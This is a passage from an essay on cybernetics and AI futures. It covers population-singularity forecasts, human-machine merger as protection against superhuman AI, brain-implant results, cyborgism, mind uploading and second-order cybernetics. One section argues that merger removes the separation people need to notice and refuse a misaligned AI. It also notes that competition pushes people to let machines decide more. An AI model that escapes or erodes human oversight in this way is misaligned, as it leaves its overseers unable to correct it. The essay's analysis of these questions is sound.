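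When the day came, the world had about 8.3 billion people, according to a figure given a month earlier in DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). The population was still growing, but many governments were more worried about low birth rates. James's *In 1963, the average woman on had about 5.3 children* (2026) puts today's average at about 2.2 children per woman. The UN expects the average to fall below the replacement rate, the level that keeps a population constant in the long run, around 2050. It has probably done so already, according to an analysis described in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026). Even then, the population can keep growing for a long time, and Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026) reports a UN projection of a peak of 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

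Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is true of the equation, which has held up less well than the Nova Scotian reader's forecast. But it is unfair to the article, which proposed families of just over two children. The world has nearly reached that average without anything much like a peoplo-stat. Some governments restricted births, most famously China's, but no one set a global target and corrected deviations from it. A real peoplo-stat would also raise the birth rate when it fell too low, and there is little sign of that so far in the many countries where it has fallen below replacement.

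### Later readings

Yakovenko, a physicist, has tried to rescue part of the equation. He fitted population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that hyperbolic growth of the kind von Foerster described began only around 1700, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Before that, growth was much slower. His method is to plot 1/N instead of N. If N = C/(t₀ − t), then

1/N = (t₀ − t)/C,

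which is a straight line that reaches zero at t₀. The data from 1800 to 2000 lie close to such a line, and it reaches zero in 2030. After 2000, they bend away from it.

To describe the bend, Yakovenko replaced t₀ − t with √((t₀ − t)² + τ²), which is never smaller than τ, so the population has a maximum of C/τ instead of becoming infinite. With C = 2.63 × 10¹¹ and τ = 32 years, it peaks at about 8.2 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062.

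The data support a slowdown, but the peak in 2030 comes mostly from the choice of formula. Yakovenko's curve is symmetrical about t₀, so the population has to start falling in the year the old line would have reached zero. The current population of 8.3 billion is already above his maximum of 8.23 billion, although he used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the UN's. The growth rate is a better test, and his formula gives about 0.4% for 2026, around half the UN's estimate. A fall of almost 30% in the 32 years after 2030 also seems very unlikely without a catastrophe.

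The blogger Scott Alexander drew a different lesson in a speculative 2019 essay, which credits most of its good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Alexander argued that for most of history, more people produced more inventions, which in turn made it possible to feed more people. The world economy therefore doubled faster and faster, heading for infinity early in the twenty-first century. Around 1960 the doubling time stopped falling. Richer parents had begun to have fewer children, so extra wealth no longer led to more inventors. In his view, this cancelled both the economic and the population singularity.

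A simple model makes the argument clearer. Let A be the level of technology and N the number of people doing research, and suppose that

dA/dt = cAN,

where c is a constant. While technology determines how many people the world can feed, N is proportional to A, so dA/dt is proportional to A² and technology becomes infinite at a finite date. If N stops growing, dA/dt is proportional to A, and growth is merely exponential. Alexander suggested that AI could restore the first case, because money could then buy researchers in the form of computers. N would again rise with A, and no one would have to raise any children.

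This explains how one singularity could be cancelled and another still lie ahead, but the model needs more support than it has. Estimates of ancient economic output are even rougher than those of population, and a hyperbola's fit to past data is no better a guide to the future than it was in 1960. The result also depends on the assumption that research stays equally productive. If discoveries get harder to make as technology advances, so that dA/dt is proportional to A^0.9 even with AI researchers, technology still grows without limit, but more slowly than any exponential, and it never becomes infinite at a finite date. With an exponent of 1.1, it would. The disagreement over whether AI's contribution to AI research will compound is in large part about whether the exponent is above or below 1, which cannot be determined from the population data. Alexander expected some other bottleneck to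 stop the growth before infinity, though he thought things could get very strange first.

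## Joining people to machines: symbiosis, cyborgs and merger as protection against AI

Some technologists hope that people can stay safe from superhuman AI, or at least stay useful, by joining themselves to it. People who knew cybernetics had already proposed three plans for joining people to machines between 1960 and 1962, none of them as a defense against AI. Writers now call almost any close connection with a machine a cyborg or a merger. These connections can be sorted more clearly by where the feedback loop closes, meaning which part of the system compares the result with the goal and makes the correction.

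### Where the loop closes

- With a tool, the person does all the comparing and correcting. A hammer has no target of its own.
- In a symbiosis, a person and a machine each do some of it. They correct each other but remain separate, and the person can reject what the machine offers.
- In a cyborg, a device joined to the body regulates some part of it without the person's attention.
- In a full merger, the human and machine parts form goals and choose actions as one agent, so neither stands outside to check the other. Valentin Turchin's super-beings, made of many people, would be an extreme case, and uploading would dispense with the biological part altogether.

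In a 1970 lecture, "Form, Substance and Difference", Gregory Bateson used a blind man and his cane to test the boundary between person and tool. He thought it was a bad question to ask whether the man's mind stops at his skin, at the cane's handle or at its tip. When the tip strikes a curb, the difference travels up the cane to the man's hand and brain, he changes his step, and the tip lands somewhere else. An explanation of his walking needs the street, the cane and the man, but the cane is no longer relevant when he sits down to lunch.

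The cane is still a tool, because it has no target and corrects nothing. A practiced user attends to the curb and hardly notices the cane, so a device doesn't make someone a cyborg just because they stop noticing it. Bateson's example also shows that a device can be part of a person's thinking during one activity and not during another. It gives no reason to expect that a device that does have goals will have the same goals as its user.

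A modern pacemaker senses each heartbeat and stimulates the heart only if a beat is late. This feedback loop runs inside the body without the patient having to think about it, which makes the patient a cyborg. A pacemaker that fires at a fixed rate regardless of the heartbeat has no feedback, so it wouldn't make the patient a cyborg.

Brain implants are a less clear case. Noland Arbaugh, who was paralyzed from the neck down in an accident, received the first implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink in January 2024. *The Merge*, Vance's profile for LIFE, calls him "the closest thing we have to a cyborg". But Arbaugh moves a cursor by intending a movement, watching the screen and correcting any error, so the feedback passes through his eyes and attention, as it does for anyone using a mouse. By the original definition, someone with a modern pacemaker is more of a cyborg than he is, and so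 is a patient whose implant detects the start of an epileptic seizure and interrupts it.

A person and a chatbot are in symbiosis as long as each corrects the other. If the person stops checking the answers, the work is automated and the person only watches. A second feedback loop may also regulate the user. A company that tunes its chatbot to keep people talking compares how long they talk against a target and adjusts the replies.

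### Three proposals from the early 1960s

In *Cyborgs and Space*, Clynes and Kline (1960) coined the word "cyborg" for an astronaut. They wanted to adapt the body to space instead of enclosing it in an artificial atmosphere, which they compared to the water a fish might carry with it to live on land. An astronaut who has to keep making adjustments to stay alive "becomes a slave to the machine". Devices that worked alongside the body's own homeostasis, without the astronaut's conscious attention, would leave the astronaut free "to explore, to create, to think, and to feel".

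Clynes and Kline's main component was an osmotic pump small enough to bury under the skin, which could already release as little as 0.01 milliliters of a drug a day for 200 days. They proposed connecting it to a sensor that would measure blood pressure. A controller would subtract the reading from a reference value, and the difference would set the dose of a drug that raised or lowered the pressure. Like a thermostat, the system could not choose its own target, and they admitted that somebody would first have to know the best blood pressure for space.

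They found one condition that no such device could handle. An astronaut having a psychotic episode might deny being ill and refuse medication, so they wanted a crewmate or controllers on Earth to be able to trigger an injection. Another person would then complete the feedback loop, possibly against the astronaut's wishes, so equipment meant to leave a person's goals alone could also override them.

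The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who had spoken at one of the Macy conferences, was more interested in thinking than in survival. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) takes its model from the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it, neither of which can reproduce without the other. In 1957 Licklider had tracked his own working hours, knowing that one person was a poor sample, and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think, by finding data, converting units and plotting graphs. If a computer had done all of that instantly, he could have done nearly seven times as much thinking (1/0.15).

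In Licklider's partnership, people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work between decisions. He added the qualification "at least in the early years". He conceded that machines would eventually dominate thinking, but expected "a fairly long interim" first. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he said the fifteen might be ten or five hundred.

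Chess had such an interim. In the years after Garry Kasparov lost to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, a person with a chess program could beat the program alone. Programs then improved until the human partner added little or nothing. In work more generally, the interim has lasted much longer than Licklider's fifteen years, but a partnership that depends on the person being better at something is safe only as long as the person stays better at it.

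The engineer Douglas Engelbart wanted to improve the whole combination of a person and their equipment. His 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, called this combination a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained. A change to one part can alter all the others. For example, he tied a pencil to a brick, found that writing became slow, large and tiring, and asked how a civilization with only such pencils would have kept records or developed long arguments. He also imagined a better tool, a typewriter that could copy passages from old drafts, so that a writer could put down thoughts in any order and rearrange them later, as people now do with word processors.

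During Engelbart's study, people joked that he was after an "intelligence amplifier", a term he credited to Ashby. He at first rejected the term because he hoped to match existing human intelligence better to its problems, not to increase it. He then accepted it because he reasoned that the intelligence belongs to the whole system. This changed Ashby's meaning, since Ashby's amplifier could keep selecting by itself once its designer had set a criterion, whereas Engelbart's does nothing without the person.

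### The argument for merger

The case for merger as protection came half a century later. Musk made it in talks and interviews from 2016, the year he founded Neuralink. Altman, in *The Merge*, a short essay of 2017, made a similar case as a leader of OpenAI. Put together, their argument has five premises:

1. People will build AI far more capable than themselves, and nobody can prevent it.
2. People who stay separate from that AI will lose a conflict with it or stop mattering.
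3. If people join closely enough with AI, they will share its abilities and it will share their interests.
4. The main obstacle is the slow connection between brains and computers, and implants can speed it up.
5. Implants can do this soon enough, and for enough people.

Altman supports the first premise by arguing that science eventually achieves whatever the laws of physics allow, so AI's progress "probably cannot be stopped". Yet he ends by calling for worldwide coordination. Countries that could coordinate a merger could perhaps also agree to slow AI down, and he doesn't explain why they couldn't.

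Altman bases the second premise on a rivalry between two species that both want to be dominant, which assumes that AI will want dominance. Musk's version doesn't need that assumption, since he thought that without a merger people might become something like house cats even if the AI was benevolent. Altman guesses that in that case humanity will be a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to a larger one.

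The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Altman wants "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else", but he doesn't explain how a connection would make the members care. Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, objected that Altman assumes the machines will want to bring people along. Musk offered an analogy that partly answers this. The human cortex is far more intelligent than the limbic system, the older part of the brain that he associated with drives and emotions, yet much of the cortex's effort goes to satisfying the limbic system. AI could become another layer on top, serving both.

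The analogy shows that a more intelligent part can serve a less intelligent one. But the cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body, and neither could leave descendants without the other. An AI system that a company trains in a data center has no such shared history with a brain, and it doesn't need any particular brain to run.

To support the fourth premise, Musk said that computers can communicate at a trillion bits a second, while a person typing on a phone manages about ten. He told a conference in Dubai in 2017 that a fast interface might solve "the control problem and the usefulness problem". An interface that let people work at a machine's pace would make them more useful, but whether it also gave them control would depend on what the machine did with their input.

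Altman has since become calmer about the subject. In 2025 he wrote that "the merge happens slowly" (quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*). In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people" (The Nation, 2026), which is closer to Engelbart than to his own essay. Others still hold the stronger view. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* says it is hard to imagine people keeping their collective grasp on the world without an accelerated fusion of man and machine.

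### Bandwidth and the balance of control

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already argued that implants were an unlikely route to greatly increased intelligence. Surgery risks infection and bleeding, which a paralyzed patient may accept, but a healthy person can get most of the same benefits from a screen and keyboard. The eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits a second, and a large part of the brain is devoted to interpreting them. Bostrom argued that a faster connection would do little because the brain would still have to interpret what arrives. Each brain also stores ideas in its own way, so a computer can't simply copy a thought into it like a file. To speed up interpretation, engineers would have to replace almost the whole brain, and anyone who could build that replacement would already have human-level AI, which wouldn't need to be implanted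 in a person.

The limit on output may also lie in the brain. In a 2024 paper, "The Unbearable Slowness of Being", the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister collected measurements of typing, speaking, video games and memory contests, and found that people act on about ten bits a second in all of them. Speaking isn't much faster than typing, as it should be if the fingers were the bottleneck. On this view, an implant would bypass the fingers, but the speed at which a person decides would still limit output.

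Even a much faster link between person and machine might leave the machine in charge. If the human part of a merged system contributes 10 bits a second to its choices and the machine part contributes 9,990, the person supplies 0.1% of the selection. An implant that multiplied the person's contribution by a hundred would raise that share to about 9%, but making the machine a hundred times faster as well would return it to 0.1%.

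A person who contributes only a small share can still be in control. Ashby chose his plumber with one bit and left the other 14.6 to the directory, and a ship's captain steers with a few words. This works because the directory and the crew fill in the details as intended. If an AI system does that reliably, a person can direct it through a keyboard. If it doesn't, the person needs to notice and refuse, and a full merger removes the separation that makes this possible. The third premise therefore assumes much of the protection that merger was supposed to provide. An implant isn't needed to make an aligned AI system safe, and it would connect a misaligned one to its owner's brain.

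Competition adds to the worry, because two merged people who are rivals in business will each gain by letting the faster part decide more, and the one who stops to think will tend to lose. Altman's own evidence that the merge has begun supports this worry. He writes that phones tell people what to do and that he found the algorithms very hard to resist. By his account, those algorithms optimize for what their creators choose, so users are already part of a feedback loop whose target someone else sets.

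Supporters can still argue, more modestly, that if companies are going to build superhuman AI anyway, people who can follow its work a little better will be better at supervising it, and that a link developed gradually can be tested along the way. This argument supports symbiosis, in which the person keeps the power to refuse.

### What implants had shown by late 2026

Neuralink had 21 trial participants in January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that it had more than 30 by late November. By then, US regulators had also allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. Like the devices of Neuralink's main rivals, the implant is for people who have lost movement or speech, but it does not cure paralysis.

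Researchers usually measure cursor control by asking a participant to select squares on a grid. If the grid has 900 squares, each correct choice carries about 9.8 bits (log₂ 900). Arbaugh began at 4.6 bits a second and later reached 8.0, according to Neuralink (2024). *Рекорд мозга* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Neuralink announced 11.32 bits a second for one participant, or about 69 correct choices a minute on such a grid. Neuralink says this is better than most people without a motor impairment can do. Laboratories use different tasks, so their records are hard to compare.

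The software changes in the same update may matter more. The company trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of brain recordings, and some users then needed about ten minutes of calibration a week instead of ten a day. It also showed a mode in which the cursor jumps straight to the target the software predicts the person wants. This saves time by moving part of the selection from the person to the machine.

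Speech implants decode the movements a person attempts to make with the mouth and throat. *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (江流川, 2026) compares Neuralink's first speech figures with earlier university results. The table's last column is based on six characters per word, including the space, and about one bit per character, a common estimate for English. It does not account for errors.

| Speech | Words a minute | Words wrong | Bits a second |
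|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, one participant, 2023 | 62 | 23.8% | 6.2 |
| University of California, San Francisco, one participant, 2023 | 78 | about 25% | 7.8 |
| University of California, Davis, one participant at home, published 2026 | 56 | under 1% in tests | 5.6 |
| Neuralink, one participant, first week, 2026 | 75 | 5.8% | 7.5 |
| Ordinary conversation | about 150 | | 15 |

Speed has hardly changed in three years, but accuracy has improved enormously. Particle News' *Brain implant lets man with ALS speak and use a computer independently* (2026) reports that the Davis participant, Casey Harrell, who has the neurological disease ALS, used his implant for about 3,800 hours without researchers present and produced nearly two million words. At 56 words a minute, he spent about 600 of those hours speaking. His system also controls a cursor, and UC Davis Health (2026) reports that he sometimes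 used it for twelve hours at a stretch and that it helps him work.

Other groups are at earlier stages. The first participant with an implant from Paradromics (2026) has chosen her own words and talked to her grandchildren by phone. Paradromics' *Think Fast* gives a rate of over 200 bits a second, but that figure comes from sheep and shows how much the electrodes can pick up, not how fast a person can decide what to say. ALS News Today's *ALS Nexus 2026* (2026) reports that Precision Neuroscience has placed its device temporarily in 68 people during brain surgery. Synchron threads its implant through a blood vessel, and none of its six trial participants died or became permanently more disabled because of it, according to McGill's *2026 Annual Report* (2026). In March 2026 China approved an implant by Neuracle for sale to people with spinal cord injuries, according to Live in the Future.

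Merge Labs, Altman's brain-interface company, appears to have reported no results in people yet. OpenAI led an investment in it in January 2026 (*The Merge is a Business Plan*, 2026). Ray Kurzweil has become an adviser to Subsense, which hopes to avoid surgery by having people inhale nanoparticles (Oreskovic, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, 2026).

These results are remarkable for patients but fall well short of supporting merger, since the best rates are close to what healthy people already manage with their hands and voices, around the ten bits a second that Zheng and Meister would predict. The results also concern only output, whereas a merger would have to carry thoughts in both directions. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that a thousand electrodes can capture at most 0.001% of the brain. Contrary Research reports that Neuralink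 plans to explore implants for enhancement once the technology has proved safe. If the number of Neuralink users doubled every year from 30, it would take about 25 years to reach a billion. Because a cursor has no interests to share with its user, none of the trials tests the third premise.

### Cyborgism

If a keyboard is nearly as fast as an implant, people who want to work closely with AI don't need to wait for one. In "Cyborgism", a 2023 post on the web forum LessWrong, Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous researcher janus proposed that AI safety researchers train themselves to think with language models. They preferred models that continue a text to models trained as assistants, and they wanted to avoid turning either kind into independent agents. The model would generate many ideas, while the person provided the goals, the long-term plan and the judgment.

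Their main example was Loom, a program that displays text as a branching tree. The model writes several continuations of a passage. The user picks one, edits it or goes back to an earlier branch, and the model continues from there. Choosing one of eight continuations takes 3 bits. A 100-word continuation contains roughly 600 bits, by the same estimate as in the table, so the user supplies about 0.5% of the selection. But twenty such choices select one path among 2⁶⁰, about a billion billion. This is Ashby's amplifier with a person as the selector, although the person can only select from what the model offers or write the passage themselves.

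Cyborgism is a symbiosis rather than a cyborg, as those terms are used here, because it depends on the user's full attention. That attention also gives it an advantage over merger as a safety measure, since the person reads each step and can reject it. Kees and janus recognized that it might not speed up safety research, and that the same tools and skills could help people build more powerful AI.

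Its weakest assumption was that the models would keep needing someone to steer them. OpenAI's agents already finish many research tasks without anyone choosing the branches. A researcher who reads every step will be slower than a colleague who doesn't, and will have to show that the reading catches enough mistakes to be worth the time.

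## The person as a pattern of information, and mind uploading

Mind uploading would copy the organization of a person's brain and run their mind on a computer. Its supporters have to show that the result would be the same person, not just a machine that behaves like them. They usually argue that a person is a pattern of information. Norbert Wiener used this idea in 1950 to suggest that someone could in principle travel by telegraph.

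### Wiener's traveler

A body constantly replaces its material, turning food and air into flesh and shedding old material as waste. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) concluded that a person's identity lies in the pattern that homeostasis maintains through these changes. He wrote that we are "not stuff that abides, but patterns that perpetuate themselves," and compared people to whirlpools in a river, which keep their shape while the water flows through them.

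Radio already transmitted patterns of sound, and Wiener imagined transmitting the pattern of a whole human body, including the brain's memories and connections. A receiver would "re-embody" the pattern in suitable matter, and the new body would have to continue the old one's processes and keep itself stable. He called the idea "highly plausible" and thought only technical difficulties prevented it.

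One difficulty was the length of the message. Wiener reckoned that a germ cell holds at least as much hereditary information as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contains, and that leaves out everything a person has learned. If a brain has 10¹⁴ connections and each takes 10 bits to describe, a teleprinter sending 50 bits a second would need more than 600,000 years to transmit all 10¹⁵ bits. A modern link at a billion bits a second would need about 12 days.

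Wiener's other difficulty, scanning a living body without destroying it, has been harder to overcome. A probe that scans every part of the body will tend to destroy tissue as it passes. Keeping the organism stable during the scan would mean slowing its activity, which in most cases would also kill the tissue. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, but the researchers worked from images of thin slices of a dead brain.

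Wiener drew a modest conclusion. He said he wanted to show that moving matter is only one way of communicating, not to write a science fiction story about telegraphing a man. An architect could stay in Europe and supervise a building in the United States by sending drawings and receiving photographs. Wiener offered no escape from death, unlike the later advocates of cybernetic immortality.

### Moravec's surgeon

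Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, did want an escape, and not only from death. Moravec, in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, presents uploading as a solution to the "annoying certainty" that superintelligent machines will overtake people in every area. This is the argument for merger again, with the biological part removed. His best-known account is in his book *Mind Children* (1988). Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article based on the book, describes the operation:

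1. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a fully conscious patient and lays a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments map the first few millimeters and record the signals there.
2. The surgeon writes a program that imitates this layer, runs it with the same inputs as the real tissue, and adjusts it until the outputs match almost perfectly.
3. The patient presses a button that makes electrodes replace the layer's signals with the program's. The patient should notice no difference.
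4. The surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the layer, and moves on to the next.
5. When the skull is empty, the surgeon withdraws the hand and the old body dies. The computer gets a new body, in the patient's choice of style and color.

Moravec's surgeon works in layers or, in the essay, in clumps of about 100 neurons, though people often describe the procedure as neuron-by-neuron replacement. At one clump a second, a brain of 86 billion neurons would take 27 years. David Ross proposed a neuron-by-neuron version in 1992. As The Anarchist Library's *Pattern Identity* describes it, tiny machines would enter through the bloodstream and replace each neuron with an artificial equivalent.

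Moravec also estimated how fast the computer would have to be. He thought a program that did the retina's work would need about a billion instructions a second. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so he multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise and got 10 trillion instructions a second. Supercomputers reached that speed in the early 2000s, somewhat ahead of his forecast, and reached Kurzweil's higher figure of 10¹⁶ in 2011. Nobody has uploaded a person, because nobody yet knows how to scan a living brain in enough detail or which details matter.

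For squeamish readers, Moravec suggested a portable computer that watches its owner for a lifetime, learns to fool the owner's friends on the phone, and takes over when the owner dies. Language models and cloned voices have made something like this possible. But it doesn't meet Moravec's own definition of a person as the pattern and process in the head and body, because an imitator can produce the same words by a different process.

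### Three premises

The argument for uploading as a form of survival has three premises:

1. A person is a pattern of organization and activity, whatever matter carries it.
2. The same pattern can run on other material, such as a computer.
3. A running copy of the pattern is the same person.

The turnover of the body's material only partly supports the first premise. It shows that nobody needs to keep the same atoms. But the body replaces them a few at a time while it goes on working, so a person could just as well be a continuous living body as a pattern. On this rival view, which Moravec calls "body identity", a person survives only through continuity of the body's material, and gradual replacement may well count as continuity. Wiener himself placed individuality in "a certain continuity of process" together with memory, which fits either view.

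Moravec's operation mainly tests the second premise, and the button makes it look more convincing than it is. If the program sends the right signals, the rest of the brain will react as it always has, and the patient will report no difference. Because this report follows from the setup, it adds no evidence that the patient's experience has survived. Chalmers has replied that it would be very strange for experience to fade gradually while the patient kept thinking normally and insisting that nothing had changed. His argument is a good reason to expect experience to survive, but it doesn't prove that it would.

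The button also tests too little, because a faithful simulation has to reproduce how the tissue changes as well as what it does now. A program could match a layer's signals for a few minutes and still be unable to form new connections. The patient would then pass the test but remember nothing of the following week.

Brains also work together with bodies and surroundings. *Artificial intelligence, extended cognition, and the narratives of cyberimmortality* criticizes AI research for treating intelligence as independent of both, and links stories of digital immortality to this view. Moravec can answer that an uploaded mind could be given a new body. The theory of the extended mind, on which a notebook or a phone can be part of someone's thinking, gives him some support because it implies that minds can use materials other than neurons. Chalmers, quoted in the National Humanities Center's *Contemplating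 Singularity*, imagined a module on a person's belt replacing some of the neurons behind consciousness.

The third premise is the weakest. Moravec imagines a transmitter that scans a traveler, takes the body apart atom by atom, and sends instructions for building a duplicate elsewhere. He holds that the traveler's pattern moves through the beam and never stops existing. In *Uploading*, the critic Filiss objects that such a process destroys a person and leaves "a reasonable facsimile". The objection is clearer if the scan does no damage. The machine produces exactly the same copy, but the traveler is still standing in the transmitter and is unlikely to agree that they could now be killed without loss. If the copy is somebody else in this case, it is hard to see how killing the traveler would make the copy the same person.

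Weiss's *Posthuman Pleasures* groups Kurzweil with Moravec, but the two differ on this point. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern water makes rushing past rocks, an image close to Wiener's whirlpool. Yet he finds it hard to regard a copy as himself while he still exists. He is also puzzled that gradual replacement could end with exactly the same machine as copying.

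If two receivers pick up the transmission, one in Paris and one in Rome, Moravec says that both duplicates are the traveler. But then the person in Paris is the person in Rome, even though one can be asleep while the other is having lunch. Moravec compares a person to a sentence, which remains one message however many books contain it. This works for sentences because they have no experiences, but two copies of a person immediately start to have different ones, and neither feels the other's pain.

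Moravec accepts that copies diverge. He thinks nothing would be lost by killing one of them at the moment of arrival, but that killing one after a year would be murder. He also expects uploaded minds to think a thousand times faster than people, so uploaded copies would diverge by a year's worth of experience in less than nine hours.

Wiener had handled this better. If an experimenter separates the first two cells of a frog's egg, each can grow into a complete frog. He saw no inconsistency in a mind similarly "forking" into two individuals who share a past and grow more and more different. He did not say that the two would be the same person.

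Gradual replacement avoids the problem of two claimants to one identity only because Moravec's surgeon throws the old tissue away. If the surgeon saved every layer and put the brain back together, there would again be two claimants, one with an unbroken train of thought and the other with the original neurons.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that strict identity isn't what people have reason to care about in survival, and that it is enough if someone in the future has the right kind of continuity with their memories and character. The third premise then becomes the claim that a running copy is about as good as ordinary survival. This version is consistent even if there are two copies, but it is a judgment about what to value, and a brain scan couldn't show that a person who cares about staying alive in their own body is mistaken.

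Uploading might not preserve the pattern for long. Moravec expects uploaded minds to trade memories and skills until each remembers "mostly other people's experiences". By the first premise, the original person would then no longer exist. He accepts this, and concludes that in the long run it makes no difference whether machines carry on the human heritage alone or together with uploaded people. That conclusion largely removes his reason for having the operation, which was to keep up with the machines in person.

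### How information lost its body

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles saw Moravec's operation as a nightmare and wondered how an intelligent man could believe in it. In *How We Became Posthuman*, Hayles (1999) traces the belief to cybernetics. In her account, people learned from cybernetics to treat information as separate from the material that carries it, and then as more important. She argues that this separation was a choice, and that participants in the Macy conferences disputed it at the time. She does not object to information theory itself.

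Shannon had left meaning out of his measure so that a message would have the same value in any context. When Alex Bavelas discussed communication in groups at the eighth conference, Shannon doubted that his own notion of information had much to do with it. At the seventh, the British researcher Donald MacKay had proposed measuring information instead by the change it makes in the receiver's mind. By that measure, "It's raining" gives some information to a person in a windowless office but almost none to someone already getting wet. Nobody knew how to measure such changes, so American engineers adopted Shannon's version.

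Hayles finds a similar dispute about the brain. In 1947 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber wrote to Warren McCulloch that a robot might do everything a nervous system does but by different methods. McCulloch replied that his theory was general enough to cover both, and conceded that it therefore couldn't show that their mechanisms were the same. He also insisted that a signal is always "embodied in a physical process".

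These exchanges support Hayles's history, but some weaken the case for uploading more than others. MacKay's measure depends on the receiver's state of mind and not on the message's medium, so "It's raining" is equally informative by telephone or by letter. A successful upload would also copy the receiver's state of mind. Teuber's objection is more serious, because Moravec's button could fail to detect a program that gets the right outputs by the wrong method.

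Hayles is less convincing about Wiener. She says his telegraph and Moravec's computer rest on the same assumptions. In *Liberal Subjectivity Imperiled*, a chapter of the book, Hayles (1999) adds that Wiener's analogies hid real differences between bodies and machines, and connects this with his clumsiness in the laboratory, where he left the experiments to colleagues. The complaint about analogies is reasonable for the 1943 article on purpose, which compared animals and machines mainly by their behavior. But in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, Bynum quotes passages from *The Human Use of Human Beings* in which Wiener says an organism's structure determines what can be expected of it. Wiener wrote that an ant's rigid body limits its intelligence, while the human body is equipped for a learning period of perhaps half a lifetime. Someone who believed this would not expect a human pattern to run on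 just any material.

The resemblance between the two men's ideas also does not show that one influenced the other. Neither of Moravec's two essays mentions Wiener, and Moravec associates the matter transmitter with science fiction and the fax machine.

Hayles points out that information always needs a medium, such as a printed page or a screen. Defenders of uploading can agree, since a whirlpool needs water and Moravec's patient gets a computer and a new body. A pattern can need a medium without needing the one it started in. Her point does count against Moravec's strangest speculation, that a person might be so abstract as to need no hardware, but he declined to press it. Hayles also writes that embodiment "can be destroyed, but it cannot be replicated". If true, this would defeat the second premise, but she doesn't identify anything in a living brain that another material could not reproduce.

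Hayles's history doesn't refute the argument for uploading, since an idea that engineers adopted for convenience may still be true, but it does remove the impression that information theory had already proved the second premise. Shannon's measure can be used to calculate how long a description of a brain must be, but not to determine whether running the description would produce a mind. The third premise would be doubtful even if nobody had ever treated information as separate from bodies. If a machine made an atom-for-atom duplicate of a living person, the duplicate would be as fully embodied as Hayles could require, and there would still be two people with the same past.

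## Second-order cybernetics: the observer as part of the system

Donald MacKay had wanted to measure information by the change it makes in a receiver's mind, which would have made the receiver part of the theory. From the late 1960s, Heinz von Foerster and his circle extended this idea to all of cybernetics. Second-order cybernetics includes the observer in what it describes, so a cybernetician who studies a system becomes part of it. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's 1943 definition of purposeful behavior had already relied on an observer's interpretation, but they studied the behavior and ignored the observer.

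### Mead's address and von Foerster's distinction

Margaret Mead liked to tell a story about a meeting in Atlanta in December 1955, where scientists were founding a society for general systems theory, the search for laws common to all kinds of systems. She suggested that they use their theory to work out what kind and size of society they needed. They laughed and asked, "You mean, that we should think about ourselves?" *Planning Organizations in Relation to Their Purposes* (Sweeting, 2025) collects her versions of the story.

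In 1967 Mead told the story to the new American Society for Cybernetics and put the same proposal to it. In an extract published by the society, she asked practical questions about how many members it wanted, how it could keep from getting steadily older, and whether it should plan to disband in ten years. The address appeared in print in 1968, the year people usually give for it. She had left it untitled, and von Foerster, who was editing the proceedings, could not reach her because she was away on fieldwork. As von Foerster (1991) recalls in *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, he called it "Cybernetics of Cybernetics" because she had spoken about cybernetics in a cybernetic way.

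The society paid little attention to the proposal, but the title spread. Von Foerster used it again for a book he made with his students in 1974, which distinguished the cybernetics of observed systems (first-order) from the cybernetics of observing systems (second-order). Mead had asked a group to apply its knowledge to its own membership and growth, whereas von Foerster was mostly interested in how an individual perceives and knows. Sweeting considers her proposal broader and more practical. Klaus Krippendorff, who heard the address, thought she was asking cyberneticians to take responsibility for what their systems were doing to society. Von Foerster acknowledged his debt to Mead, but he took from her the idea of a field that applies to itself, not a theory of the observer.

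Second-order cybernetics is easy to confuse with "The Second Cybernetics", a 1963 article by Magoroh Maruyama about positive feedback, which he thought cyberneticians had neglected in favor of negative feedback. One of his examples was a growing city. More people produce more garbage, which breeds more bacteria, which cause more disease, which reduces the population. Only the last link turns an increase into a decrease, so the loop counteracts growth. But more people also bring modernization and better sanitation. Sanitation reduces disease, and less disease means more people. This loop has two reversing links, which cancel out, so it amplifies growth. In general, a loop with an even number of reversals gives positive feedback, and one with an odd number gives negative feedback. Good's intelligence explosion belongs to the second cybernetics in Maruyama's sense because it is a positive feedback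 loop. It does not belong to von Foerster's second-order cybernetics, which requires an observer within the system.

### The Biological Computer Laboratory

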